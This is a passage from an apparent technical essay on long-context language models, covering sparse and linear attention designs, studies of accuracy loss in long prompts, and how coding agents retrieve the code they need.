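The weights w_h also depend on the current token. The layer keeps the positions with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, and runs ordinary attention on those alone. In the bug fix from the first section, the indexer should give the definition of refreshToken a high score when the model processes a call to it. If the definition isn't kept, that layer can't attend to it, whereas full attention would give it at least a small weight.

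V4 shortens the history before selecting from it. In about half of its layers, it uses learned weights to merge the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry. A million tokens become 250,000 entries, from which the larger model, V4-Pro, selects 1,024. The remaining layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all of the roughly 7,800 resulting entries. Every layer also attends to the last 128 tokens uncompressed, so the model has full detail for only the most recent code and must rely on merged entries for anything earlier.

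In V4-Pro's published settings, attention has 128 query heads of size 512 and the indexer has 64 heads of size 128, so scoring one entry takes a sixteenth as many multiplications as attending to it. The table shows the estimated work one layer does for one new token after a history of a million tokens.

| Type of layer | Entries the indexer scores | Entries the layer attends to | Multiplications |
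|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention with the same heads | none | 1,000,000 | 131 billion |
| Four tokens per entry, then selection | 250,000 | 1,152 | 2.2 billion |
| 128 tokens per entry, no selection | none | 7,941 | 1.0 billion |

Each type of layer does roughly 60 to 130 times less work than full attention would. In the layers that select, the indexer does more than 90% of the remaining work.

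DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache of V3.2, which already used sparse attention. Computation falls less than the cache partly because V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, compared with 37 billion for V3.2. DeepSeek estimates that the smaller V4-Flash, which uses 13 billion, needs 10% of V3.2's computation and 7% of its cache.

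The next version shares work between layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a 40-layer model whose first two layers attend only to the last 128 tokens. Of the other 38, only four store keys and values for the whole history. Another four use an earlier layer's cache but make their own selection from it, and the remaining 30 reuse both the cache and the selection. Each layer still computes its own queries, so two layers can weigh the same selected entries differently.

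According to DeepSeek, this cache uses 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs. The figure follows from the published settings. Each entry uses 256 bytes for 512 four-bit numbers, 32 for scaling factors and 68 for the indexer's key, or 356 in total. Three of the four layers that store entries merge two tokens into each entry, and the fourth stores one entry per token, so a token needs 3 × 356/2 + 356 = 890 bytes. The only other memory is a small, fixed-size store in each layer for the last 128 tokens.

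The cache for a million tokens therefore takes up less than a gigabyte, compared with 328 gigabytes for the 70-billion-parameter model in the previous section. A cache that small is easy to store, and DeepSeek keeps it for at least 72 hours, so the model can resume after an overnight pause without processing the whole history again.

V4.1-Flash also saves computation on new input. The second half of the network takes its long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20, so most of a prompt only has to pass through the first 20 layers. The model uses 8 billion parameters per input token and 16 billion per output token, which suits agents because their input is far longer than their output.

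### The quadratic term that remains

DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash's computation per generated token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 to a million tokens. DeepSeek calls this "nearly constant", but computation still grows with length because the four layers that store a cache score the entire history for every new token. The first cache-storing layer in the second half of the network also selects up to 16,384 entries, and later layers that make a new selection search only those entries instead of the full history.

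At a million tokens, the four full scans cover 2.5 million entries and take about 10 billion multiplications per token, compared with 16 billion for the model's parameters. DeepSeek reports a much smaller increase than that ratio suggests because it counts a four-bit operation as a quarter of a sixteen-bit one, and the indexer works in four bits. That weighting is reasonable for estimating the load on hardware that runs four-bit arithmetic faster. If every multiplication counted equally, the scans would add more than half to the total.

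Because each token requires a scan of the whole history, the work for a complete prompt still contains a quadratic term, though with a very small coefficient. For the 70-billion-parameter model with full attention, the quadratic term equals the parameter term at about 107,000 tokens. For V4.1-Flash, the same calculation gives about 2.6 million tokens, even without a discount for four-bit arithmetic. The model accepts at most a million tokens, so its quadratic term always stays smaller than its parameter term. If it could accept a code base of ten million tokens in a single prompt, the quadratic term would be nearly four times as large as the parameter term.

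This weakens the sceptic's premises that attention's computing demands limit how much code a model can process and that nobody can repair such faults within the present design. V4.1-Flash is still a transformer, and its designers have moved the point where attention dominates by a factor of about 24, although differences in model size account for part of that. They haven't removed the growth itself, and the proofs suggest they can't without some risk of error. Picking out the best matches for every token is closely related to the search for the largest inner product, which Gupta and colleagues use to prove their lower bound. The shortlist avoids repeating the search by relying on one layer's selection, so no later layer can select an entry that the first one left out.

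### What sparse attention loses in practice

The cleanest way to measure what is lost would be to train two models that differ only in their attention, but the models compared in DeepSeek's reports also differ in size and training data. The table gives some of DeepSeek's own scores for these models before the final stages of training that turn them into assistants.

| Test | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
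|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, programming tasks | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| HumanEval, short programming tasks | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 |
| LongBench-V2, questions on long texts | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 45.2 |

On BigCodeBench, all three newer models score lower than V3.2, but on HumanEval they all score higher. If heavier compression damaged coding ability in general, scores should fall on both tests. On long texts, V4.1-Flash scores slightly higher than V4-Flash with a quarter of the cache, but clearly lower than V4-Pro, which uses three times as many parameters per token. Either the stronger compression or the smaller network could explain the gap with V4-Pro.

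Testing finished agents gives a better idea of whether the savings prevent useful work. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash solved 74.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE v1.1, a test of software engineering, against 74.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes tasks that require specialist scientific knowledge, it scored 31.2%, against 51.8% for Opus 5. If DeepSeek's measurements are right, a model with sparse attention can do well on at least some realistic coding tasks. We can't tell from this comparison how much performance is lost by using sparse attention instead of full attention, because Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published the designs of their leading models, which may also use sparse attention.

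DeepSeek names two remaining risks. The first is that the selection may miss something important in situations that its tests didn't cover. The second comes from how the server restores a session. To save storage, the server keeps the detailed record of recent tokens only briefly. When that record is missing, the server rebuilds it from only the last 128 tokens, although an exact reconstruction would need thousands. The rebuilt values are approximate and depend on where the stored part of the session ended, so the same text can produce slightly different internal states. DeepSeek says that this barely affects response quality and that it has seen no systematic loss from either risk.

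### Linear attention and its fixed-size state

Linear attention avoids the scan altogether. Gupta and colleagues describe the simplest version as a way to approximate ordinary attention. Before normalisation, attention adds up the values v_j, each multiplied by the exponential of q · k_j. For small x, the exponential of x is close to 1 + x. With that replacement, the sum becomes

sum over j of (1 + q · k_j) v_j = (sum of v_j) + (sum of v_j k_jᵀ) q

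Neither sum on the right depends on the query, so the model can keep both as running totals and discard each token's key and value after updating them. With a head size of 128, the second total is a table of 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, whether the model has read a thousand tokens or a million. Practical designs use functions other than 1 + x but rely on the same rearrangement.

However, a table of this size can return at most 128 values without mixing them up, because no more than 128 keys can be at right angles to one another. Beyond that, new information interferes with old. Full attention avoids this interference because it stores every key and value separately.

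Gated DeltaNet, a linear method that Alibaba uses in some of its Qwen models, makes better use of the space. It first looks up what the state S currently returns for the new key k, and then stores only the difference from the new value v:

new S = αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

α controls how quickly old content fades, and β controls how strongly a new value replaces the old one. Suppose a program sets a timeout to 30 and later changes it to 60, and the model uses the same key of length 1 for both. Plain linear attention adds the two values and returns 90. With α and β both equal to 1, the rule above returns 60. Kimi Linear, a 2025 design from Moonshot AI, refines this rule by giving each channel of the state its own fading rate.

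Moonshot's Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next both use three linear-attention layers for every layer of full attention. Only a quarter of the layers need a cache that grows with the context, which accounts for the memory savings of up to 75% that Moonshot reports. Moonshot also reports up to six times the generation speed at a million tokens, and better scores than a full-attention model with the same training. This comparison is closer to the clean test missing from DeepSeek's reports, although Moonshot ran it on its own design and on a fairly small model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token.

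These hybrids keep some full-attention layers, so their compute still has a quadratic term, with about a quarter of the usual coefficient. Alman and Yu's impossibility result therefore doesn't apply to them. A single attention unit is enough for the document task, so a hybrid can in principle do it with its full-attention layers.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese developer MiniMax committed more heavily to linear attention, then abandoned it. Its MiniMax-01 and M1 models used seven linear layers for every full one, but M2, released in October 2025, uses full attention throughout. MiniMax explained in a post at the time that its hybrids had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests it used during development, but larger models showed clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning. The team built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it matched full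 attention on that test. They could not be sure that the test would predict performance at still larger scale, or that the hybrid had no other hidden faults.

Alman and Yu cite a proof by Sanford and colleagues that gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble with linked steps. The task is to find where a symbol last appeared, take the symbol that followed it, then look that one up the same way, and so on. Transformers can do this, but a family of approximations to attention that need less computation can't. A programmer does something similar when tracing a value through a chain of function calls. The proof doesn't cover hybrids, whose full-attention layers can do some of the lookups, so it makes MiniMax's finding more plausible but doesn't explain it.

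MiniMax also had practical reasons. Linear attention was more sensitive to low numerical precision, and its software was less mature. Some features still needed work, including prefix caching, which keeps coding agents affordable. A server can cut an ordinary KV cache at any token and reuse everything before the cut. Linear attention keeps only a running total, so a server that has reached token 100,000 can't return to the state at token 90,000 unless it saved a copy there.

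Moonshot's and MiniMax's results don't necessarily conflict. The companies used different linear attention methods, different proportions of full attention and different tests, and MiniMax's problems appeared only in larger models. MiniMax still expected the advantages of more efficient attention to grow as contexts lengthen faster than computing power improves.

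## How well models use a long context

More efficient attention makes it practical for a model to read a million tokens, but the model may still use them badly. Developers advertise the size of the context window, but the practical limit is the effective context, the length up to which the model still meets a stated level of performance on a given task. Effective context therefore varies with the task and the level of performance required, even though the model's context window is fixed.

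Tasks that use the same long context can require very different amounts of work from a model. If an entire code base is in context, the model only has to match one string to find where the code defines refreshToken. To learn why a login fails, it may have to trace a call through five files, and each lookup depends on the one before. To confirm that no function still accepts an old credential, it has to consider every function in the project.

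*Recursive Language Models* (2025) shows that the effect of prompt length depends on the task. GPT-5 performed well on longer prompts when it only had to find a single fact. Its performance declined faster, and at shorter lengths, on OOLONG, a test where the answer depends on nearly every line, and on a variant where the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries. The work in that variant grows with the square of the length, as it does in the document comparison that Alman and Yu used for their proof.

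### From hidden sentences to context rot

In early tests, researchers hid one sentence, the "needle", in a long document, the "haystack", and questioned the model about it. Lee's *Context rot* (2025), an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, recounts how Greg Kamradt tried this on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 in 2023. Both models did worse as the document grew, especially when the needle was near the middle. Liu and colleagues documented the same weakness in *Lost in the Middle*. Developers worked hard on the problem, and by March 2024 Claude 3 did much better.

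Harder tests followed. RULER (2024) added tasks such as keeping track of variables, and showed that many models could not make good use of their full advertised windows. By late 2025, according to *Recursive Language Models*, frontier models could reliably solve RULER's tasks with more than a million tokens. NoLiMa (2025) removed the words that the question and the needle have in common. For example, the needle might be that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Lee reports that with a 32,000-token prompt, GPT-4o fell from 99% to 70%, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 94% to 48%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 88% to 30% and Llama 4 Scout from 82% to 22%. The models usually answered correctly when the prompt was short, so they did know that the opera house is in Dresden.

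The best-known study of the problem is Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025). Chroma makes software for retrieving information, so it benefits if developers distrust long prompts. It tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. In the main experiments, it kept the question and needle the same and varied only the length of the surrounding text and the needle's position in it, using eight lengths and eleven positions.

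Accuracy fell as the context got longer in every experiment. It fell faster when the needle was less similar in meaning to the question. Adding a single near-match, such as advice from a professor when the question was about advice from a classmate, lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. The needle's position made no notable difference, so models apparently no longer did worse with information in the middle of the context, at least on this task. Models did better when Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order, a result Chroma cannot explain.

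Another experiment used 306 questions about earlier conversations between a user and an assistant. Models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. The gap was widest for Claude models, partly because they often declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the history didn't contain two dates that were there. This counts as a failure in the test, although a programmer might prefer it to an invented answer. GPT models more often gave confident wrong answers when near-matches were present.

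Chroma's simplest task was to copy a text of up to 10,000 words, all identical except one. Accuracy fell as the text grew, but this is weak evidence about context length because the model has to write more as well as read more. A 10,000-word copy has 400 times as many chances for a mistake as a 25-word copy.

### Longer inputs or harder tasks

In the copying task, as in much of this research, longer inputs usually come with harder tasks, which makes the effect of length hard to isolate. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), for example, tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 questions about short passages averaging 1,000 tokens and 500 questions about texts averaging 95,000. The paper argues that using texts of natural length gives stronger evidence of cause than padding or cutting them. But the two sets of questions came from different collections, so the questions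 about long texts might have been harder at any length.

A better method is to take problems that a model can already solve and add only irrelevant text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, using sums of three variables, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions on many subjects and short programming tasks. They placed the facts at the start, the question at the end and filler in between, either essays or whitespace. In a third version, they masked the filler so that the model attended only to the facts and the question, as it would in a prompt without filler, but the two were farther apart.

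They separately tested whether the models could still find the facts. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B copied out 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without error, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Model | Filler | Sums | School mathematics | Multiple choice | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
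| Llama 3.1 8B | masked | −50.0 | −19.6 | −21.1 | −50.0 |
| Mistral 7B | masked | −34.0 | −15.1 | −11.8 | −7.9 |
| GPT-4o | whitespace | 0.0 | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | whitespace | 0.0 | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |

The table leaves out Claude because the paper prints identical figures for it on two tasks, evidently by mistake. Length alone clearly harmed the two small models. GPT-4o and Gemini lost much less, and Gemini even improved at mathematics. The paper's title is accurate for small open models of 2024 but overstates the effect on the larger ones. But 30,000 tokens is a short context for a coding agent, so the larger models might lose more at the lengths agents reach.

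Length also had a smaller role in other controlled tests. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) had models work through many items in one prompt. Success rates fell as the number of items rose, but stayed broadly similar when the researchers kept that number constant and more than doubled the length with meaningless sentences. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) padded questions that had up to 100 possible answers. The padding hardly affected Gemini models, so their trouble with 100 options came mainly from telling similar options apart. Some other models lost a lot of accuracy, particularly when the padding was English prose.

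For coding agents, the most relevant evidence comes from *ProgramDistill* (2026), a benchmark built from interactive web apps. Its deeper tasks require more repairs that depend on one another. Nine models scored lower on deeper tasks, and their contexts were also longer, but context length does not appear to explain the decline. Scores kept falling beyond a depth of four, although contexts grew little after that point. Deeper tasks also had lower scores among runs with similar context lengths. Among runs of the same task, longer contexts were associated with slightly better results (a correlation of +0.11).

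This last figure doesn't prove that long contexts are harmless, because the agents chose how much to read. Reading more files may help an agent find the fault more often, which could offset any harm from the extra text. Still, if context rot were the main reason agents fail, the correlation should be negative. On these tasks, the difficulty of combining several repairs seems to matter more.

### Why accuracy falls

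A popular explanation is that attention gets spread too thin. Suppose that one earlier token is relevant and has a score of 10 before the softmax, and that all the others score 0. With n other tokens, the relevant one receives a weight of

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n)

The weight is 96% with 1,000 other tokens, 18% with 100,000 and 2% with a million. To restore it to 96% at a million tokens, the model would have to raise the score to about 16.9. It can learn to do that, so dilution makes the task harder but not impossible. Lee quotes an Anthropic blog post that likewise describes a limited "attention budget" that every new token depletes.

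The experiments support this account only in part. Du and colleagues found that whitespace generally did less harm than essays, so the number of tokens is not the only factor. The small models still got worse with masking, which removes dilution entirely because the masked tokens receive no attention.

Masking leaves only the distance between the facts and the question, so the result suggests that the problem lies in how models represent position. By itself, the attention formula ignores word order, so most models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The score then reflects the distance between the two. A model that rarely saw large distances in training may handle them badly. Developers often extend a context window by rescaling these angles. Chroma, for example, extended the window of the Qwen models it tested from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens this way.

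Masking may itself have caused some of the damage, because neither model had learned to work with a large gap in its input. Llama lost 50 points on programming with masked filler but only 19.4 with whitespace. If masking removes a source of harm, we would expect it to cause the smaller loss.

A shortage of long training examples is closely related to the problem with positions. Du and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the problem to the uneven distribution of positions in training, where short distances are far more common than long ones. They consider this consistent with their own results and the steadier performance of the commercial models. The explanation is plausible but hard to test from outside, because few developers publish the lengths of their training texts. DeepSeek is an exception, though it gives few details. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the company trained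 the model's sparse attention from the start on sequences of 64,000 tokens, a sixteenth of the window it now supports. A direct test would require training otherwise identical models with different shares of long text.

The evidence is strongest for near-matches, because Chroma added them one at a time to an otherwise unchanged prompt. Near-matches are common in code, where a project may contain several functions called refreshToken or a test file that copies half of the function it tests.

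Superseded information is a special case of the same problem. After an agent edits a file, its context contains both the old version and the new one, and the developer may also have changed an instruction. Models could plausibly confuse old and new information, but there is little evidence that this is worse than other confusion. One of Chroma's four near-matches was a statement that the speaker withdrew with "but not anymore", and it wasn't among the two that misled models most often. In the questions about past conversations, models without extended reasoning did best on those where a fact had changed. Neither test involved code or a conflict between two instructions.

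Another possible cause, identified in *Reasoning Shift* (2026), is that models reason less when the prompt is longer. Adding a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer additions cut it by half. The researchers also ran 30 mathematics problems 50 times each, with and without the extra text. Accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard problems, as one would expect if the model stopped reasoning too soon. If this is a major cause in other models too, developers may be able to fix much of the decline by training models to reason differently, without changing the attention mechanism.

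### Long-context tests on code

*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely cited figures for code. It has two parts, both built from discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The first has 443 multiple-choice questions about 98 projects, with the whole project included in the prompt. The second has 600 bugs from 61 projects, 100 at each of six prompt lengths from 32,000 to a million tokens. For each bug, the prompt contains the report, the files that the real repair changed and enough randomly chosen files to reach the intended length. The model has to write the repair in one attempt without tools, and it succeeds only if all the associated tests pass. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed.

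| Model | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 6 | 5 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 10 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Jamba 1.5 Large, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2.5 14B fixed between none and 3% at any length.

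Claude's fall from 29% to 3% has become standard evidence for context rot in code. *The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026), for example, cites it to argue that agents should receive only selected parts of a project. With 100 bugs at each length, the fall is too large to be chance, but there are two reasons to doubt that length caused all of it.

First, no project appears at more than one length, since the numbers of projects at the six lengths add up to exactly 61. The million-token bugs come from only seven projects, and larger projects may simply have harder bugs. The researchers were already filling the prompts with random files, so they could have avoided this problem by padding the same bugs to every length.

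Second, the longest prompts may have exceeded Claude's context window. By the paper's averages, a prompt at the 256K level contained 62 files of about 4,200 tokens each, or roughly 260,000 tokens. The paper lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet's window as 256,000 tokens, but Anthropic advertised 200,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a million-token window, fixed about as many bugs at 256,000 tokens as at 32,000, and its performance declined only beyond that.

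GPT-4.1 was the best model overall on the questions, but it fixed almost nothing even at 32,000 tokens, where the older GPT-4o fixed 11%. Something other than length must have caused the low repair score, perhaps the strict format that the benchmark requires for repairs.

Accuracy on the questions didn't fall steadily with length. GPT-4.1 rose from 72.6% at 32,000 tokens to 80.0% at a million, while Gemini 2.5 Pro slipped from 75.2% to 69.8%. Only Qwen2.5 14B fell sharply, from 70.2% at 512,000 tokens to 40.0% at a million. The questions are easier than the repairs, since guessing alone scores 25%. In an early version, general programming knowledge was enough to answer 64% of them. The researchers removed those that GPT-4 could answer without seeing the project, but other models may still know some of the remaining answers.

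Because every model received the entire prompt at once, these results don't show how a coding agent would do if it could search the project and run the tests. *LoCoBench* (2025), another benchmark, notes that long-context tests for code have mostly measured comprehension and completion, and less often complex work across many files. Programmers who use agents have their own rule of being careful once the window is about 40% full. Grabowski calls this a rule of thumb, not a proven threshold, and none of the measurements above suggests a fixed percentage for all models and tasks.

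### How 2026 models score

DeepSeek tested several early-2026 models on MRCR and CorpusQA with a million tokens of context. In MRCR, the prompt contains many similar requests and their answers, and the model has to reproduce one particular answer, such as the third poem on a given subject. CorpusQA consists of questions about a large body of text, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes it as closer to real use.

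| Model | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| V4-Pro, maximum reasoning | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| V4-Flash, maximum reasoning | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| V4-Pro, no reasoning | 44.7 | 35.6 |
| V4-Flash, no reasoning | 37.5 | 15.5 |

DeepSeek ran all the tests itself, which makes the comparison more consistent, but the results haven't been independently confirmed. It couldn't test GPT-5.4 because too many requests failed. The tested models are no longer the newest, and Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol may do better.

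For DeepSeek's own models, MRCR scores were stable up to 128,000 tokens and declined beyond that. In 2025, NoLiMa had found steep losses at 32,000. The two tests differ, so these figures don't measure how much later the decline now begins. But RULER results also suggest improvement, since models that once failed the test can now solve it at a million tokens. On retrieval, the decline has become smaller and begins at greater lengths.

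Reasoning greatly improves a model's use of long context. With the same weights and the same million tokens, V4-Pro scored 44.7 on MRCR without reasoning and 83.5 with it. The information was therefore available in both modes, even with compressed attention, but the model failed to use it when it had to answer at once. Effective context depends on both the model's design and how much it reasons after reading. This fits the finding that long prompts shorten reasoning, although DeepSeek didn't test that explanation.

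Models can struggle with harder tasks even when the input fits well within the context window. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and several open models on synthetic tasks, keeping the length at 128,000 tokens while raising the difficulty in several ways. Many models did quite well on the easier versions, but every model's score fell sharply as the tasks got harder. Most runs had a limit of 16,000 output tokens, so some models may have run out of room to reason. Even so, the result shows that a good retrieval score at 128,000 tokens reveals little about performance on other tasks of the same length.

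### A context of 100 million words

In a July 2025 interview that Lee quotes, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei claimed that developers could already build a context window of 100 million words, which he compared to the number of words a person hears in a lifetime. Lee thinks a lifetime of experience would be more than a billion tokens, but he doesn't doubt that Anthropic could build such a window. He objects that models don't effectively use the million tokens they already have.

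Amodei's remark looks reasonable as a claim about engineering. A hundred million words are roughly 130 million tokens. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash caches 890 bytes per token, so it would need about 120 gigabytes for them, which fits in the memory of a few processors. The 70-billion-parameter model with full attention would need about 44 terabytes. Reading the text would take a lot of computation with either model, nearly all of it for attention.

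The accuracy tests stop at about a million tokens, so they don't show whether a model could use a window of 100 million words, which is about 130 times longer. DeepSeek's models already lose accuracy when the context grows eightfold, from 128,000 tokens to a million. Retrieval has improved quickly enough that a future model might find a single fact in 100 million words. But on tasks where nearly every line matters, GPT-5's performance was already declining at lengths far below a million tokens.

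## Working on code that does not fit in the context

Experienced programmers maintain projects of millions of lines, most of which they have never read. They search for the part that matters, read it and look up more as they need it. The strongest reply to the objection about context is that an agent could work the same way. If it can find the relevant code, it needs room only for that code, so it matters much less that many projects exceed any context window or that models lose accuracy as a context fills up.

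The reply depends on how well agents select what to read. Today's agents search a project's text, retrieve code by its meaning, send subagents to explore, and compact their history to make room.

### Searching the text

The simplest method is text search, as in the bug fix in the first section. The model picks a string, a program such as grep finds every line that contains it, and the model opens the files that look relevant and searches again.

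Suppose an agent has to add a second argument to refreshToken. It searches for the name and finds the definition, five calls in other files and two in the tests. It edits all eight places and runs a type checker, which reports any call that still has only one argument. If the project were a hundred times larger but no more code used the function, the search would add no more tokens to the context. The search also needs no preparation and always reads the current files.

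Text search works less well when the model doesn't have the right search term. If a user complains of "getting thrown out after a while", the relevant code may use "token refresh", "session renewal" or some other term. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) compared grep with a tool that searches by meaning, using small models trained to locate code. With grep, the models had to infer each project's vocabulary and refine their queries from the results. The models that searched by meaning chose the right files more accurately on both benchmarks. On one benchmark, however, a 1.7-billion-parameter model identified the exact functions more accurately when it used grep.

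Very common words cause the opposite problem, because a search for "update" may return thousands of lines. *ContextSniper* (Luk, Najafi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that fail to repair a fault, then reread whole files and repeat broad searches without finding what they missed. Its tool filters what the agent reads and passes on short excerpts. On 50 repair tasks, the tool cut token use by 51.5%, and the number of successful repairs differed by one. The agent evidently didn't need much of what it had been reading, though 50 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate loss of quality.

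### Searching by meaning

Embedding retrieval requires an index. Software cuts the project's files into chunks, and a separate model turns each chunk into a vector, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The same model turns the query into a vector q, and the software returns the chunks whose vectors c have the highest cosine similarity:

similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

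The complaint about getting thrown out can therefore lead to refreshToken even though the two have no words in common. But searching this way is less precise than text search. An agent following a call to its definition needs one particular name, but the index returns similar ones. A chunk may also contain only half a function, or a method without its class. The index also reflects the code at the time of indexing, so after a few edits the agent may retrieve lines that no longer exist.

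Code that closely matches the task in meaning can still be the wrong code to read. *Rivet* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to write `is_json_serializable`, a function that checks whether a value can be stored as JSON. Retrieval by similarity may return other code about JSON, but the agent also needs the project's helper functions, the code that will call the new function, and the configuration, none of which has to mention JSON. If the agent doesn't see the callers, it may write a function that returns the wrong kind of value.

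Their tool first estimates where the new code belongs, then follows imports, calls and configuration links from there. On average, it solved 3.7 to 5.2 percentage points more tasks than the best competing method. However, the researchers allowed only 4,000 or 8,000 tokens of context, and the advantage may shrink when an agent can read more.

### Sending a subagent

A subagent is a separate run of a model with its own context. For example, the main agent might have it find where the project checks for expired credentials. The subagent reads 50,000 tokens of code and returns a paragraph, and only that paragraph enters the main agent's context. This keeps the main context short, but the paragraph doesn't show what the subagent overlooked or left out.

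*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with embedding retrieval. One agent could query an index, list the project's structure and read files. The other had no index but could plan, search the text and delegate to a subagent. Using each design, four models answered 720 questions about 15 Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers and agreed with the majority of three software engineers on 84% of a sample of 800.

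| Model | Correct with retrieval | Correct with subagents | Cost per correct answer, retrieval | Cost per correct answer, subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | 42.8% | $0.21 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 44.2% | $1.05 | $1.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 39.7% | $0.18 | $0.86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 58.2% | $0.01 | $0.29 |
| All four | 65.2% | 46.2% | $0.32 | $0.74 |

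Retrieval did better than subagents with every model, but about two-thirds of the overall gap comes from Gemini 3 Flash. With subagents, that model did worse than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it did far better with retrieval. It may have worked badly with this harness. Without Gemini 3 Flash, the averages are 57.1% for retrieval and 48.4% for subagents.

The researchers also classified every failure. Of the 990 failures with subagents, 41.8% happened at the hand-off, when the main agent failed to get a usable result from the subagent or failed to use it. In 91% of those cases, the main agent still gave a fluent, confident answer, so the user had no sign of the failure. If it had correctly answered all the questions that failed at the hand-off, its score would have risen to about 61%, so the hand-off could account for most, but not all, of the gap. With retrieval, the agent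 searched at length and never found the right code in 53.6% of its 631 failures.

The test conditions favoured retrieval. The projects never changed, so the index was never out of date. Each conversation had only one question, so the main agent gained little from a clean context, which matters more in a long session. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues acknowledge both points. They also ran both designs in an open-source framework rather than in Claude Code or Codex, whose subagents may hand over results more reliably.

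Other comparisons had different results. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues cite SWE-Explore, in which agents that explored a project located the lines relevant to a repair better than classical retrieval did. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) compared text search and vector search on records of conversations and found their relative performance changed with the harness, even when the texts stayed the same. There is no good evidence that one method is best for all coding work, and an agent can use several.

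### How much of the relevant code agents find

*ContextBench* (2026) directly measures whether an agent read the right code, which its success rate doesn't show. The benchmark covers 1,136 programming tasks from 66 projects in eight languages. For each task, experienced developers started from the real solution and traced the functions, classes and variables it depends on. The resulting "gold context" averages four files and 460 lines. As a check, GPT-5 attempted each task several times using only those lines. If every attempt failed, other developers annotated the task again.

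The researchers then recorded which code each agent collected. Recall is the share of the gold context that the agent collected, and precision is the share of the collected code that belongs to the gold context. The table covers a subset of 500 tasks, and every agent used GPT-5.

| Agent | How it searches | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
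| mini-SWE-agent | basic shell commands | 68% | 71% | 61% | 30% | 47.2% |
| Agentless | embedding retrieval | 61% | 35% | 46% | 32% | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | special tools for files | 73% | 54% | 48% | 23% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | special tools for files | 73% | 40% | 47% | 20% | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | a graph of the code | 72% | 34% | 58% | 20% | 51.2% |

The simplest agent, mini-SWE-agent, found the largest share of the relevant lines, and *ContextBench* concludes that the more elaborate agents may be over-engineered. That conclusion holds for search but not clearly for solving tasks, where mini-SWE-agent came fourth of five. Differences of three or four points on 500 tasks could also be due to chance.

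All five agents missed at least 39% of the relevant lines, yet they solved about half of the tasks. Evidently, some solutions don't need all of those lines, or the model can guess what the missing code does. Poor selection therefore hurts these agents but often doesn't stop them from solving the task.

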